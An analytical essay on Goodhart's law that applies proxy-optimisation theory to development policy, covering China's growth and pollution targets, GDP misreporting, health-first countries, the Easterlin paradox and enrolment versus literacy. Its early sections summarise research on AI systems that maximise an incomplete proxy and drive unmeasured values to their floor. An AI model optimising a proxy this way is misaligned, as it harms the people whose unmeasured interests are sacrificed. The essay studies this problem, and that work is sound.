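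*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default for AI systems under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The claim about the turning point is well supported, since that point depends on extreme cases that hardly anyone has observed. It is harder to show that a strong effect is the default. Heavy-tailed errors are enough to produce a negative correlation at the top, but the goal ends up worse than it began only if the largest errors fall on the worst cases, and the theorems do not establish how often that happens.

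Governments also select far less strictly than the theorems assume. The theorems describe a cutoff that rises without limit, but there are only about 200 countries to choose from. When policy does damage, it does so mostly by changing how people behave.

A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows why that is more dangerous. They drew 100,000 settings for an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown. Their measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift. It correlated at 0.8 with actual satisfaction, but the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had an actual score of 986. The best setting available had an actual score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this as evidence about real platforms.

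### When both measures draw on the same effort

Setting a target for a clinic gives its staff a reason to work differently, whereas a foundation that only selects clinics leaves them as they were. The time staff spend on the target may come out of other work. The standard economic treatment is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of its examples is a teacher who can work on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which it does not. The question is whether paying a bonus for test results will help or harm the teaching of higher-order thinking.

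It depends on how the tasks interact in what economists call the teacher's private cost of effort. The tasks are substitutes if more work on basic skills makes work on thinking more burdensome, for instance because the teacher is already tired. They are complements if it makes that work easier, perhaps because pupils who read fluently are easier to draw into a discussion. Write C₁₂ for the amount by which an extra unit of effort on basic skills raises the cost of the next unit of effort on thinking, and C₂₂ for how quickly the cost of effort on thinking rises by itself. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills then changes effort on thinking by −C₁₂/C₂₂. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best bonus per unit of basic-skills effort is

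bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking is worth to the school.

Suppose basic skills and thinking are each worth 1 per unit. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, each unit gained on basic skills lowers thinking by half a unit, and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is 1, the gain and the loss cancel, and the school should offer no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. If the ratio is −0.5, effort on thinking rises along with effort on basic skills, so a narrow target is a good idea. The best bonus is then 1.5, more than the basic skills are worth on their own.

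Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. How hard the contractor finds the work depends only on total hours, not on how they are divided. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the contractor to spend every hour on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage.

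A fixed wage works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some unrewarded work. Up to a point, the contractor doesn't mind working and will divide those hours as the homeowner asks. In the model, even a trivial bonus ends that willingness. Real contractors would hardly abandon all care for so little money, so the result should be read as a limiting case. The assumption about unrewarded effort is more realistic, and it matters a lot for schools and clinics, where much of the valuable work has never had a reward attached.

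Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to protect the unmeasured task. An employer can separate the jobs, so that one teacher handles basic skills and another handles thinking, or restrict how employees use their time. Some evidence suggests that firms behave as if they understood the problem. Fast-food franchisees, who own the outlet, pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, while managers of company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive on sales or profits. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the outlet's long-term value run down. This evidence shows how firms write contracts but does not measure the harm they were trying to avoid.

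*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies pay based on a measure that differs from the employer's real objective, and concludes that it generally gives imperfect incentives even to people who don't mind risk. The quality of the incentives depends on how closely each action's effect on the measure matches its effect on the objective. The totals can be highly correlated even when these effects are not. Suppose test scores and learning have a correlation of 0.9 across schools because good schools have better teachers. A teacher under pressure to raise scores can explain fractions, which raises both; drill last year's questions, which mostly raises scores; or hold a debate, which mostly raises learning. If drilling adds the most points per hour, the teacher will drill, regardless of the correlation across schools.

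### Spending the whole budget on what counts

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) applies the idea of a shared budget to AI. It describes the world by a list of attributes that people value, each with a minimum level. More of any attribute is better, but increasing it uses up limited resources. A robot, standing for any AI system, receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others. Neth calls this a subset proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and points out that the model also applies to people, for example in a university department that maximises its number of publications.

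Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a platform that cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The platform does best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. If it maximises only revenue plus engagement, and the other two attributes cannot fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the simulation, true value at first rose along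 with the proxy, then levelled off and fell below its starting point. The eventual loss occurred for every pair of attributes they put in the proxy.

Neth's own example is simpler. There are two good things, say happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of either costs twice as much as the one before, which favours a balance. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so someone starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness alone. One possible path is this:

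| Stage | x | y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rest of the budget spent on x | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The starting point uses only 16 of the 20 units in the budget. Using the other 4, which we can call slack, raises happiness without reducing beauty and brings the total close to its maximum. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty, and each further gain requires a larger loss. Giving up the last two units of beauty raises happiness by only a quarter of a unit. Someone who watched only x would see it rise at every stage.

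From a start at (2, 2), the same push also ends at (4.25, 0), but the total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. This start used only 8 of the 20 available units. Whether maximising the proxy was a mistake therefore depends on the starting point as well as the proxy.

The result also depends on the floors, meaning how low each attribute can fall. If a rule had kept beauty from going below 2, the push from (3, 3) would have stopped at (4, 2), with a total of 6 and no loss. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would end at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this pattern. If a condition they call compactness holds and the floor under an ignored attribute is low enough, maximising an incomplete proxy eventually brings true value below any given level. Compactness means, roughly, that nobody can keep moving in one direction forever while staying within the budget and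 above a given level of value. In the example, letting beauty fall forever would lower the total because no saving on beauty can raise happiness above 4.32.

Neth has two objections to this theorem. The first is that it implies a disaster only when the floors are low, and they may not be. The second is that compactness excludes any scale of value that limits how bad things can get. That seems too restrictive, since a proxy can fail even if the worst outcome is only moderately bad.

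Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state, at least one ignored attribute is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to a best possible state. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some ignored attribute is above its floor today and every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy will then eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance.

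These conditions are easier to understand and check than compactness. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once we know that beauty will fall to its minimum, and that any world with beauty at its minimum is worse than ours, little remains to prove. A theorem cannot settle the difficult questions of whether a real policy would push beauty that low and how bad the minimum would be. Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run and do not show how soon the harm would begin.

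Neth also calculates the loss from maximising a proxy. In the example, maximising happiness alone ends 2.40 below the best possible state, 1.75 below the start at (3, 3), and 0.25 above (2, 2). Finding out how to measure beauty and then maximising the true total would be worth doing if the effort used up less than 2.40 in value. Where better measurement is impossible, Neth suggests stopping as soon as things seem to be getting worse, which requires only a rough sense of whether they are improving.

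Two of the model's assumptions make its results too pessimistic when applied to human development. The first is that cutting an ignored attribute always frees resources for the others. Sick children learn less, so a government that maximised learning could not cut child health to its floor without also reducing learning. The second is that the budget is fixed, whereas economic growth enlarges it. If the push on x had also raised the limit from 20 to 40, x could have reached 5 with y still at 3. Someone who cared only about x would still cut y to gain another 0.29, but a government with other goals might well leave y at 3.

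### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures of this type into four variants, which often occur together. One variant, which they call regressional, is the loss that always comes from selecting by an inexact measure. It is why the foundation's clinics averaged 3.03 on B instead of 3.37.

The extremal variant occurs when a push moves conditions outside the range where people observed the original relationship. Sometimes the relationship was always more complex than it looked. For instance, a straight line fitted to poor countries' shelter scores would predict far too much improvement from further growth. In other cases, the relationship itself may change at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

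In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link. In the simplest case, someone changes the number and nothing else. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave geography students answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve the teacher's performance rating. The action can also change a shared cause. Suppose pupils' scores on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores on both tests may rise while the correlation between them falls, because the pupils now differ less in the skill that linked the two. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this need not make the outcome worse, although pushing further may achieve less.

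The adversarial variant requires other people with their own aims. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that the British in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Campbell's example of burglars making doubtful confessions is better documented.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant is not really what Goodhart's law was about, and that the adversarial variant is too broad to be much use. Both criticisms are reasonable for policy cases. A purely regressional effect makes a target's results disappointing, but it cannot by itself make a neglected goal worse. Almost every policy target involves people with their own aims, so calling a case adversarial does not show whether they worked harder, moved effort from elsewhere or falsified the figures.

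### What the policy cases can test

The models suggest four things to look for when a government or donor pushes on one measure.

Spare capacity should delay the harm to other goals. Where nurses have spare hours or a ministry has unspent money, the targeted measure can rise without taking anything from other goals, which may even improve. The same target should do more damage in a school with a full timetable than in one where teachers are often absent, because getting an absent teacher into the classroom adds teaching time. Since the harm can be delayed, good results in the first year are weak evidence about results in the fifth.

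A floor, such as a legal minimum, inspections, complaints from parents or professional pride, should limit how far performance on a neglected goal falls. But an employer can't enforce a minimum standard for something nobody observes, so the goals most at risk are valuable, hard to observe and dependent on unrewarded effort. If performance on a goal was already near its floor, it had little room to fall, and the absence of a decline would not show that the target was harmless.

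If measures are correlated because they share causes, the effect on the other measures should depend more on how a policy raises its target than on which measure it targets. Training more nurses should improve other measures as well as child survival, while moving existing nurses into a single campaign may not, even if child deaths fall by the same amount. When tasks are complements, pushing one should also raise the other. The theory can therefore explain either an improvement or a decline in an untargeted measure, so without evidence on the mechanism, almost any result could fit it.

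More pressure should widen the gap between the target and an audit measure. Larger rewards, more years under the target and more freedom in how to meet it all give people more chances to find actions that raise only the target measure. The examples with slack and heavy tails suggest that the neglected goal first improves and then declines as pressure grows, so the effects of mild targets may be a poor guide to those of severe ones. Researchers who train AI systems can vary the pressure on purpose, but governments seldom do, so the most useful policy cases are those where the stakes changed sharply or differed between otherwise similar places.

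## Economic growth as a target that many other measures depend on

When several measures are correlated because they share a cause, strengthening that cause should raise all of them. Economic growth seems likely to be such a cause, since it gives households and governments more to spend. Pritchett (2024), in *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing*, found that poverty fell in nearly every case where the median household's consumption grew. In Bangladesh, extreme poverty fell a great deal even though the consumption of the richest tenth grew about one percentage point a year faster than that of the poorest tenth.

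Those countries grew for many reasons, and growth was not always a target in the sense used here. It was in China, where the careers of local officials depended for decades on how fast their economies grew.

### How growth became the way to get promoted

A 1984 reform gave China's provincial governments the power to appoint city leaders (a city here is a prefecture, which usually includes a lot of countryside). These leaders compete for promotion mainly with others in the same province, and Kefan Chen describes regional GDP growth as a primary benchmark in that competition. City governments' quarterly reports often include their growth ranking within the province, according to *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023).

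A leader's chance of promotion dropped sharply after 57, so younger leaders had the most to gain. The reward had no ceiling, since faster growth always looked better. Leaders were also largely free to choose how to achieve it, for instance by offering land to factories or tolerating their pollution. Few governments have pushed this hard on one indicator for so long.

### Longer lives and dirtier air

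Basic living conditions in China improved greatly. The World Bank estimates that the number of Chinese people in extreme poverty fell by close to 800 million over four decades. The United Nations estimates that deaths before age five fell from about 54 per 1,000 births in 1990 to about 7 in 2020. Easterlin, Wang and Wang's *Growth and Happiness in China, 1990-2015* shows life expectancy rising alongside GDP throughout that period. By 2012, virtually every urban household had a washing machine and a refrigerator, and these appliances had become common in the countryside, where almost nobody had owned them in 1990.

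The growth target was only one cause of China's gains. Market reforms and foreign trade also drove growth, and life expectancy had already reached the mid-60s by 1980, when the country was still very poor. But nothing in this record suggests that pushing for growth weakened its correlation with survival or material living standards.

Air quality got worse. Some deterioration was to be expected because emissions tended to rise with income across countries, but the pressure on officials seems to have added to it. In *Target-setting, political incentives, and the tricky trade-off*, Du and Yi (2022) compared cities' growth targets with their fine-particle pollution from 2001 to 2010 and found a trade-off, which they attribute to leaders' political incentives. They also argue that the trade-off tends to disappear once superiors judge leaders on the environment as well.

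*Land use supervision and environmental pollution* describes how stricter enforcement of land rules led to more pollution. The central government set up bureaus to police land use, and violations fell. But the pressure to meet growth targets, which had caused the violations, remained. City leaders now had less industrial land to offer, so they relaxed pollution rules instead. Pollution rose more in cities whose leaders had stronger promotion incentives.

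### Cutting sulphur dioxide at the expense of growth

China had tried to control air pollution before it changed how it judged officials. In 1998, the central government placed 175 cities in the Two Control Zones, one for acid rain and one for sulphur dioxide. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and damages the lungs. Mines in these cities had to limit the sulphur in their coal, and new power stations burning high-sulphur coal had to install scrubbers.

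In late 2005, the central government went further and made cutting sulphur dioxide emissions the main criterion for evaluating city mayors and Party secretaries. Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, studied the effects with a method called difference-in-differences. Cities in the Two Control Zones faced stricter emission goals than others, so the new criterion should have affected them more. The estimated effect on growth, for example, is

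(change in growth in zone cities) − (change in growth in other cities).

If growth slowed by 2 percentage points in the zone cities and by 0.5 points elsewhere, the estimate would be −1.5 points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all cities equally, such as a national recession. The estimate is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

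Chen, Li and Lu found that the new criterion significantly reduced both emissions and GDP growth. They concluded that leaders in the zone cities were willing to give up some growth to meet the stricter goal. If these cities had still had easy ways to cut emissions, their leaders could have done so without slowing the economy. Once superiors enforced both goals, progress on one partly reduced progress on the other, as when a teacher's two tasks are substitutes.

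The method may overstate how much growth the country as a whole lost. If a factory moves from a zone city to another city, growth falls in the first and rises in the second, and the subtraction counts both changes even though national output might hardly have changed. The method also counts both changes when emissions move with the factory, so the national cut in emissions may have been smaller than estimated.

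Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Wealth, health, and happiness*, asked whether the 1998 zones policy left residents better off overall. They estimate that it cut a typical zone city's sulphur dioxide emissions by about 8,920 tons and residents' monthly incomes by about 5.2%. To compare these effects, they used household surveys from 214 cities to estimate how much happiness changed with pollution and income. On those estimates, cutting emissions by 10,000 tons was worth about 110 yuan a month to each resident.

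The cleaner air was therefore worth about 98 yuan a month. Wang and colleagues put the net gain at 59 yuan, which implies that the lost income was worth about 39. So a policy that slowed growth may have made people happier. But Wang and colleagues calculated this gain from separate estimates, and did not observe happiness rising because of the policy. Also, if the surveys understate how much income matters to happiness, clean air will look more valuable than it is.

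### Rewards for growth with a floor under air quality

From 2006, China's five-year plans set non-binding targets for growth and minimum standards for things like emissions and poverty. Although the growth targets were not binding, leaders who achieved more growth had a better chance of promotion. Leaders who missed a minimum standard could lose the chance of promotion or even their job, and they got nothing extra for beating it. These minimum standards work like the floor under beauty in Neth's example.

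Cao and colleagues studied air quality targets in 311 cities between 2015 and 2019. Provinces typically required a city to have a certain number of clean days a year, meaning days with an air quality index of 100 or less. (Higher numbers mean dirtier air, and the average was about 78.) If the target is 250 days, a city that has its 250th clean day in mid-November has met it whatever happens in the rest of the year, while a city with 199 clean days and 50 days left has already failed.

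Leaders could tell when these dates arrived because monitoring stations published their readings. Cao and colleagues compared air quality just before and just after each date, adjusting for weather, season and the individual leader. A city's economy and geography do not change overnight, so a sudden jump in pollution probably reflects a change in what officials did. They also split cities by whether growth in the previous quarter was above or below their province's median, since leaders of slower-growing cities were under more pressure to catch up.

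| | All cities | Faster-growing cities | Slower-growing cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| After meeting the target early | 4.8 points dirtier | 1.5 points dirtier (not statistically significant) | 7.8 points dirtier |
| After the target became impossible | 4.8 points cleaner | 6.2 points cleaner | 4.7 points cleaner |

These changes are small compared with the index's ordinary variation between days and between cities, but they came when leaders' incentives changed. Factories seem to have contributed, since sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored firms rose after a city met its target and fell after the target became impossible to meet.

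Air improved once a city had failed. Its leader still had reason to limit the damage, because superiors punished large failures more than small ones. Compared with cities that met their targets, those that missed narrowly were 6.7 percentage points more likely to face official criticism the next year, and those that missed by more were 11.6 points more likely. In Cao and colleagues' theoretical model, failure also removes any chance of promotion, so the leader gains nothing from extra growth and puts all remaining effort into clean air.

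Air quality deteriorated mainly under leaders who had arrived from elsewhere. Leaders promoted from within the city kept it fairly steady, perhaps because they cared about the place. The deterioration was also smaller in cities that the environment ministry ranked every month.

An earlier version of the paper, *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, described the slackening as leaders gaming the air quality floor. By 2023, the paper described it as a natural response that the central government had intended. The later reading seems right, because a target of 250 clean days gives a leader no reason to want a 251st, and the government could have set a higher target if it wanted more.

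The researchers also argue that leaders do more for the environment under a floor than they would without one. This is plausible, but comparing days before and after a date cannot test it, because every city in the comparison had a target. Cao and colleagues cite an encouraging estimate that China reduced air pollution by 40% between 2013 and 2020 while its economy grew by about 6.5% a year. However, the severe haze of 2013 prompted several other measures, so it is hard to know how much the floors contributed.

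A floor also needs honest measurement. In the 2000s, when local governments ran their own monitors, a suspiciously large number of days fell just on the clean side of the cutoff. The central government then introduced automatic monitors and took over 1,436 stations, and Cao and colleagues found no such excess in their own data. *Strategic capture* (2025) suggests that cities have since cultivated relationships with the contractors who run the monitors, so some doubt remains about the readings. Officials can get around river monitoring more crudely, because a station only measures pollution from upstream. In one study that Cao and colleagues cite, officials were stricter with polluters just upstream of a station than with those just downstream.

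### Growth that happened only on paper

GDP figures are as easy to falsify as air quality readings, and harder to check. Officials whose careers depend on the figures may control the bureau that calculates them. The economist Luis Martinez looked for exaggeration by comparing official growth figures with satellite measurements of the brightness of countries' lights at night. More economic activity generally produces more light, and governments cannot easily fake the light.

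*Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) had already shown how to combine the two sources. For countries with poor national accounts, it concluded that the best estimate of growth gives roughly equal weight to the official figure and the figure predicted from night-time lights.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) finds that autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in night-time light. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so an autocracy that reports 10% growth would really have grown by about 7.4%.

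Martinez found that the gap remained after allowing for many differences between countries. It was also larger when governments had stronger incentives to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so. Autocracies might differ in how much light their economies produce, for example because they have more heavy industry, but that would not explain this pattern. Martinez says in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that the exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption. Autocracies avoid inflating figures such as trade, which other countries can check against their own records.

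Democratic governments are also tempted to over-report. Chan and colleagues found that over-reporting tends to come before a rise in a government's popularity. An overstatement of about 1% was associated with a 0.5% increase in the share of people intending to vote for it.

Misreporting could also explain part of the trade-off that Chen, Li and Lu found. After 2005, leaders of zone cities had less reason to exaggerate growth and more reason to understate emissions, so both official figures could have fallen somewhat even if the factories had not changed. Falsification on this scale would not overturn the broader Chinese record, however, because that record includes real material gains, such as refrigerators in nearly every urban home.

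### Good health on a low income

Some governments targeted health instead, and raised it far above what their countries' incomes would predict. UNDP's first *Human Development Report*, in 1990, drew attention to Sri Lanka, where life expectancy was 71 years and income was about $400 a head. In Costa Rica, life expectancy was 75 and income was $1,610. Life expectancy was lower in some richer countries, at 65 in Brazil, where income was $2,020, and 64 in Saudi Arabia, where it was $6,200. In the Indian state of Kerala, life expectancy was about 73 in the early 1990s, compared with about 60 in India as a whole, although Kerala's income per head was no higher than the national average.

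The economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen explained such cases in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) by distinguishing two ways for a poor country to improve survival. South Korea relied on rapid growth that reached most of the population and helped pay for public services. Costa Rica and Sri Lanka provided health care, schooling and food support while they were still poor. Drèze and Sen also put China before its market reforms in this second group, which fits its high life expectancy in 1980.

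Sen later explained how poor countries could afford this. Basic health care and schooling depend mostly on labor, and wages are low in poor countries, so a nurse or teacher costs much less there than in a rich country. A government with little money can therefore still improve health a good deal.

Pritchett replies that no country has reached a high level of basics while its GDP per capita stayed low. This conflicts less with Drèze and Sen's position than it first appears to, because their examples show that one or two measures can be much better than a country's income would predict, while Pritchett's claim concerns all 14 basics together. Life expectancy is only one of the 14, and hiring nurses at low wages does not provide sewers, electricity or solid housing.

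The famous cases also did not stay poor. Costa Rica's income is now over $23,000 per person in UNDP's figures, which adjust for local prices, and Sri Lanka's is roughly $12,000. Kerala has become one of India's richer states, helped by money its migrants send home. Good health and schooling may have contributed to this growth, or the same capable governments may have produced all three.

Growth also matters for survival well beyond the poorest countries. Pritchett calculated the percentage fall in child mortality with each 1% increase in consumption across countries. The effect grows until consumption reaches about $40 per person per day, then shrinks slowly. The calculation compares countries at different incomes, so it has the usual weaknesses as evidence of causation, but it suggests that a poor country that has reduced child deaths through cheap public services will still need growth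 to bring them down the rest of the way.

Putting health first therefore seems to have worked well for health, with little sign of damage to other measures. But the countries that did so differ widely in how people rate their own lives. Costa Rica ranks near the top of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, while Sri Lanka, which went through a severe economic crisis in 2022, ranks 134th out of 147 countries. Sri Lanka's average score on the ladder question was 4.01 out of 10, almost the same as Ethiopia's.

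### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that at any one time richer people were happier than poorer people, but that Americans had not become happier as their country grew richer. This is known as the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so they gain little when everyone's income rises. Another is that they get used to what they have and start to want more.

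China seemed an ideal place to test whether economic growth raises life satisfaction. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues, 2012) uses six series of surveys covering two decades in which GDP per capita rose at least fourfold. In the longest series, from the World Values Survey, life satisfaction fell by 0.53 points on a 1-to-10 scale between 1990 and 2007. Judging by differences between countries in 1990, growth as large as China's over the two decades should have raised it by 0.6 points.

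Exaggerated growth cannot account for this. If China overstated its growth by Martinez's average of 35%, its GDP per capita would have risen to about 2.8 times its starting level over 19 years, rather than four times. If satisfaction depends on the logarithm of income, it should still have risen by about 0.45 points.

The average also masks a widening gap between rich and poor. According to IndustryWeek's *Economic Growth Sows Unhappiness in China*, 68% of the highest-income group and 65% of the lowest reported high satisfaction in 1990. By 2010, the figures were 71% and 42%.

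Satisfaction fell until some point between 2000 and 2005, then partly recovered, reaching 6.85 in 2012, compared with 7.29 in 1990. GDP growth was near its fastest when satisfaction was near its lowest. Easterlin, Wang and Wang attribute the pattern to changes in jobs and the safety net. Before the reforms, workers in state firms had jobs for life, and their employers provided housing, health care and pensions. Between the early 1990s and 2004, 50 million of the 78 million people in these firms lost their jobs. The government was moving resources from small firms that relied on labor to large firms that relied on expensive machinery, which raised both output and unemployment.

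On this account, people were made miserable by how the government raised growth, not by growth itself. One of its methods took away something people valued, and the extra income did not make up for the loss. Pollution fits the timing less well, because coal use rose at close to its fastest rate after 2005, when satisfaction was recovering. This counts against Wang and colleagues' emphasis on clean air, although a national trend could easily hide an effect that appears when comparing cities.

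The 1990 survey put China just below most developed countries for life satisfaction, even though it was one of the poorest countries in the sample. Easterlin and his co-authors defend the figure by noting that every social group reported high satisfaction, and that the Soviet Union, which had similar guarantees of work, had almost the same average. This defense is reasonable, but the argument still relies heavily on one survey.

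The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, the best-known critics of the paradox, argued in 2008 that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income at about the same rate between people, between countries and within a country over time. They used more countries and longer series than earlier researchers, who they thought had missed the effect because they had too little data and because survey questions had changed. Easterlin usually answers that happiness rises and falls with the economy in the short run but does not follow growth over decades. By Stevenson and Wolfers's estimate, satisfaction in China should have risen by about a full point, which is even harder to reconcile with the Chinese surveys than the 0.6 points above.

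Newer evidence from China is more favorable to growth. Clark, Yi and Huang found that all groups reported a better quality of life in the 2010s, and that the gap between rural and urban people was narrowing. In the *World Happiness Report 2026*, China is among the countries with the largest gains since 2006–2010, and now averages 6.07. But this gain is measured from near the bottom of the earlier slump, and the report uses the ladder question, which follows income much more closely than life satisfaction does.

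Of the 136 countries compared over the same period in the *World Happiness Report 2026*, 79 became significantly happier and 41 became significantly less happy. Among western industrial countries, fifteen had significant falls and only four had significant gains, although most of them grew richer. In the report's statistical model, doubling GDP per capita is still associated with a ladder score about 0.2 points higher when health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption stay the same. Growth could add more than this if it improved some of those other factors, or less if it came with the kind of insecurity that China went through.

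People in China seem to have judged their economy by their chances of keeping a job. In 2002, with unemployment near its peak, 48% told pollsters the economic situation was bad. In 2014, when GDP was growing considerably more slowly, only 6% did.

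## School enrolment and clinic births, where use of a service rose faster than its quality

Economic growth gives people more money to spend as they choose. A government that wants children to read or babies to survive can also act directly through schools and clinics. The number of users is the easiest thing to count, so the usual targets are enrolment and the share of women who give birth in a clinic. Countries where these are higher tend to have better outcomes, but neither figure measures the quality of the service. The correlation predicts the effect of raising them only if the service stays as good as it was and new users benefit as much as earlier ones did.

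Suppose a government persuades more women to give birth in clinics. The change in the death rate among newborns is

(share of births that move to a clinic) × (their risk in the clinic − their risk at home)
\+ (share of births already in clinics) × (change in the risk of a clinic birth).

Suppose 20% of births already take place in clinics, where 2% of babies die, and another 10% now move there from home, where their risk was 4%. The clinics get crowded, and the risk for every baby born in them becomes 3%. Moving is still a sensible choice for the newcomers, and their lower risk reduces the overall death rate by 0.1 percentage points. But the risk rises for births that would have been in clinics anyway, which adds 0.2 points, so more babies die overall.

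### Goals that counted pupils

In 1990, governments meeting in Jomtien, Thailand, set out to provide primary education for all children by 2000. They missed that date, and in 2000 a second conference, in Dakar, moved the deadline to 2015. The second Millennium Development Goal set the same deadline for ensuring that boys and girls everywhere would be able to complete a full course of primary schooling.

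The United Nations tracked this goal by enrolment, by the share of pupils who reached the last grade of primary school, and by literacy among people aged 15 to 24. Despite the literacy indicator, the target itself concerned time in school, so a country could meet it even if its pupils had learned very little. Many African governments abolished primary school fees in the 1990s and 2000s. The United Nations estimated that primary enrolment in developing regions rose from 83% in 2000 to 91% in 2015. The goals that followed in 2015 also required "effective learning outcomes".

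### Literacy after five years of school

Few developing countries tested pupils in a comparable way before 2000. *The Long-Run Decline of Education Quality in the Developing World* (Le Nestour, Moscoviz and Sandefur, 2022) uses tests of adults instead. Since 2000, interviewers for two large household survey programmes have asked women, and in some countries men, to read a few simple words aloud in a language of their choice. A woman tested in 2005 at age 49 was at primary school in the 1960s, so her result is evidence about the schools of that time.

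Le Nestour and colleagues defined education quality as the predicted literacy of someone with five years of schooling. They estimated it for people born between 1950 and 2000, covering women in 87 countries and men in 58. Adults may forget how to read, or learn late, and these effects are hard to separate from changes in schools because age equals survey year minus birth year. The researchers had to assume that, apart from ageing, adults did not steadily gain or lose literacy from one survey to the next. That seems reasonable, since people who never went to school rarely learned to read later.

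In most countries, quality fell or changed little. Between women born in the 1960s and women born in the 1990s, it fell by more than 10 percentage points in 46 countries, rose by more than 10 in two, and changed by less in 38. (These counts conflict with the paper's statement that the change was below 10 points in over two thirds of countries.) The average fall in sub-Saharan Africa was about 25 points. Among Ethiopian women with five years of schooling, nearly all of those born in the 1960s could read, compared with roughly 60% of those born in the mid-1990s.

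Literacy in the whole population still rose because many more people went to school. Between women born in the 1950s and those born in the 1990s, the share with at least five years of schooling rose by 60 percentage points in South Asia and 40 in sub-Saharan Africa.

Bangladesh shows how the two trends combine. According to figures that Pritchett took from the study's first draft, 28.5% of women born in 1958 completed grade five, and 87.3% of those who stopped there could read. For women born in 1999, the figures were 84.3% and 73.8%. If women who stayed on longer read no better than those who stopped, the share who had completed grade five and could read rose from

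0.285 × 0.873 = 25% to 0.843 × 0.738 = 62%.

If quality had stayed at its old level, the share would have reached 74%, so Bangladesh got about three quarters of the gain it would have had without the decline. The link between schooling and reading weakened, but the country was still much better off for expanding schooling.

Countries where more women went to school also had better schools, with a correlation of 0.38, but within countries over time the correlation was −0.38. Anyone who had used the differences between countries to predict the effect of expansion would have wrongly expected quality to rise.

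### How much of the decline is real

The first version of the study showed a much steeper fall in India, which *The Economist* printed as a chart. Jean Drèze, co-author of *Hunger and Public Action*, then wrote to the researchers that the Indian results looked suspicious. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the study, issued a correction in 2023.

The researchers dropped a 2005 survey after deciding that it had measured literacy differently. Women with four or five years of schooling did about 10 points worse in 2015 than women born in the same years had done in 2005. They were unlikely to have forgotten how to read, because a new survey in 2019 found no further loss, and it is hard to see why forgetting would have stopped in 2015. Without the 2005 survey, the estimate for young Indian adults with five years of schooling stayed below 40%. The estimate for older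 generations fell, especially for women, so the decline between generations was gentler.

The mix of children in school has also changed, and better reading surveys would not solve that problem. Suppose 40 of every 100 children go to school and 90% of them learn to read. Another 40 then enrol, from poorer homes, and half of them learn. Literacy among pupils falls from 90% to 70%, although no school has got worse and 56 children can now read instead of 36. Literacy among children who stop after grade five can fall for a similar reason. As secondary education expands, more of the good readers carry on, and those who stop are increasingly the ones who struggled.

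Le Nestour and colleagues looked for signs of this in women's adult height, which reflects health and nutrition in childhood. Among women born in the 1960s, those who had gone to school were 0.47 centimetres taller than women in general. Among those born in the 1990s, the difference was 0.27 centimetres, so schools had probably become less selective. But schooled women were getting taller on average, so later pupils may have started school healthier and better nourished than earlier ones.

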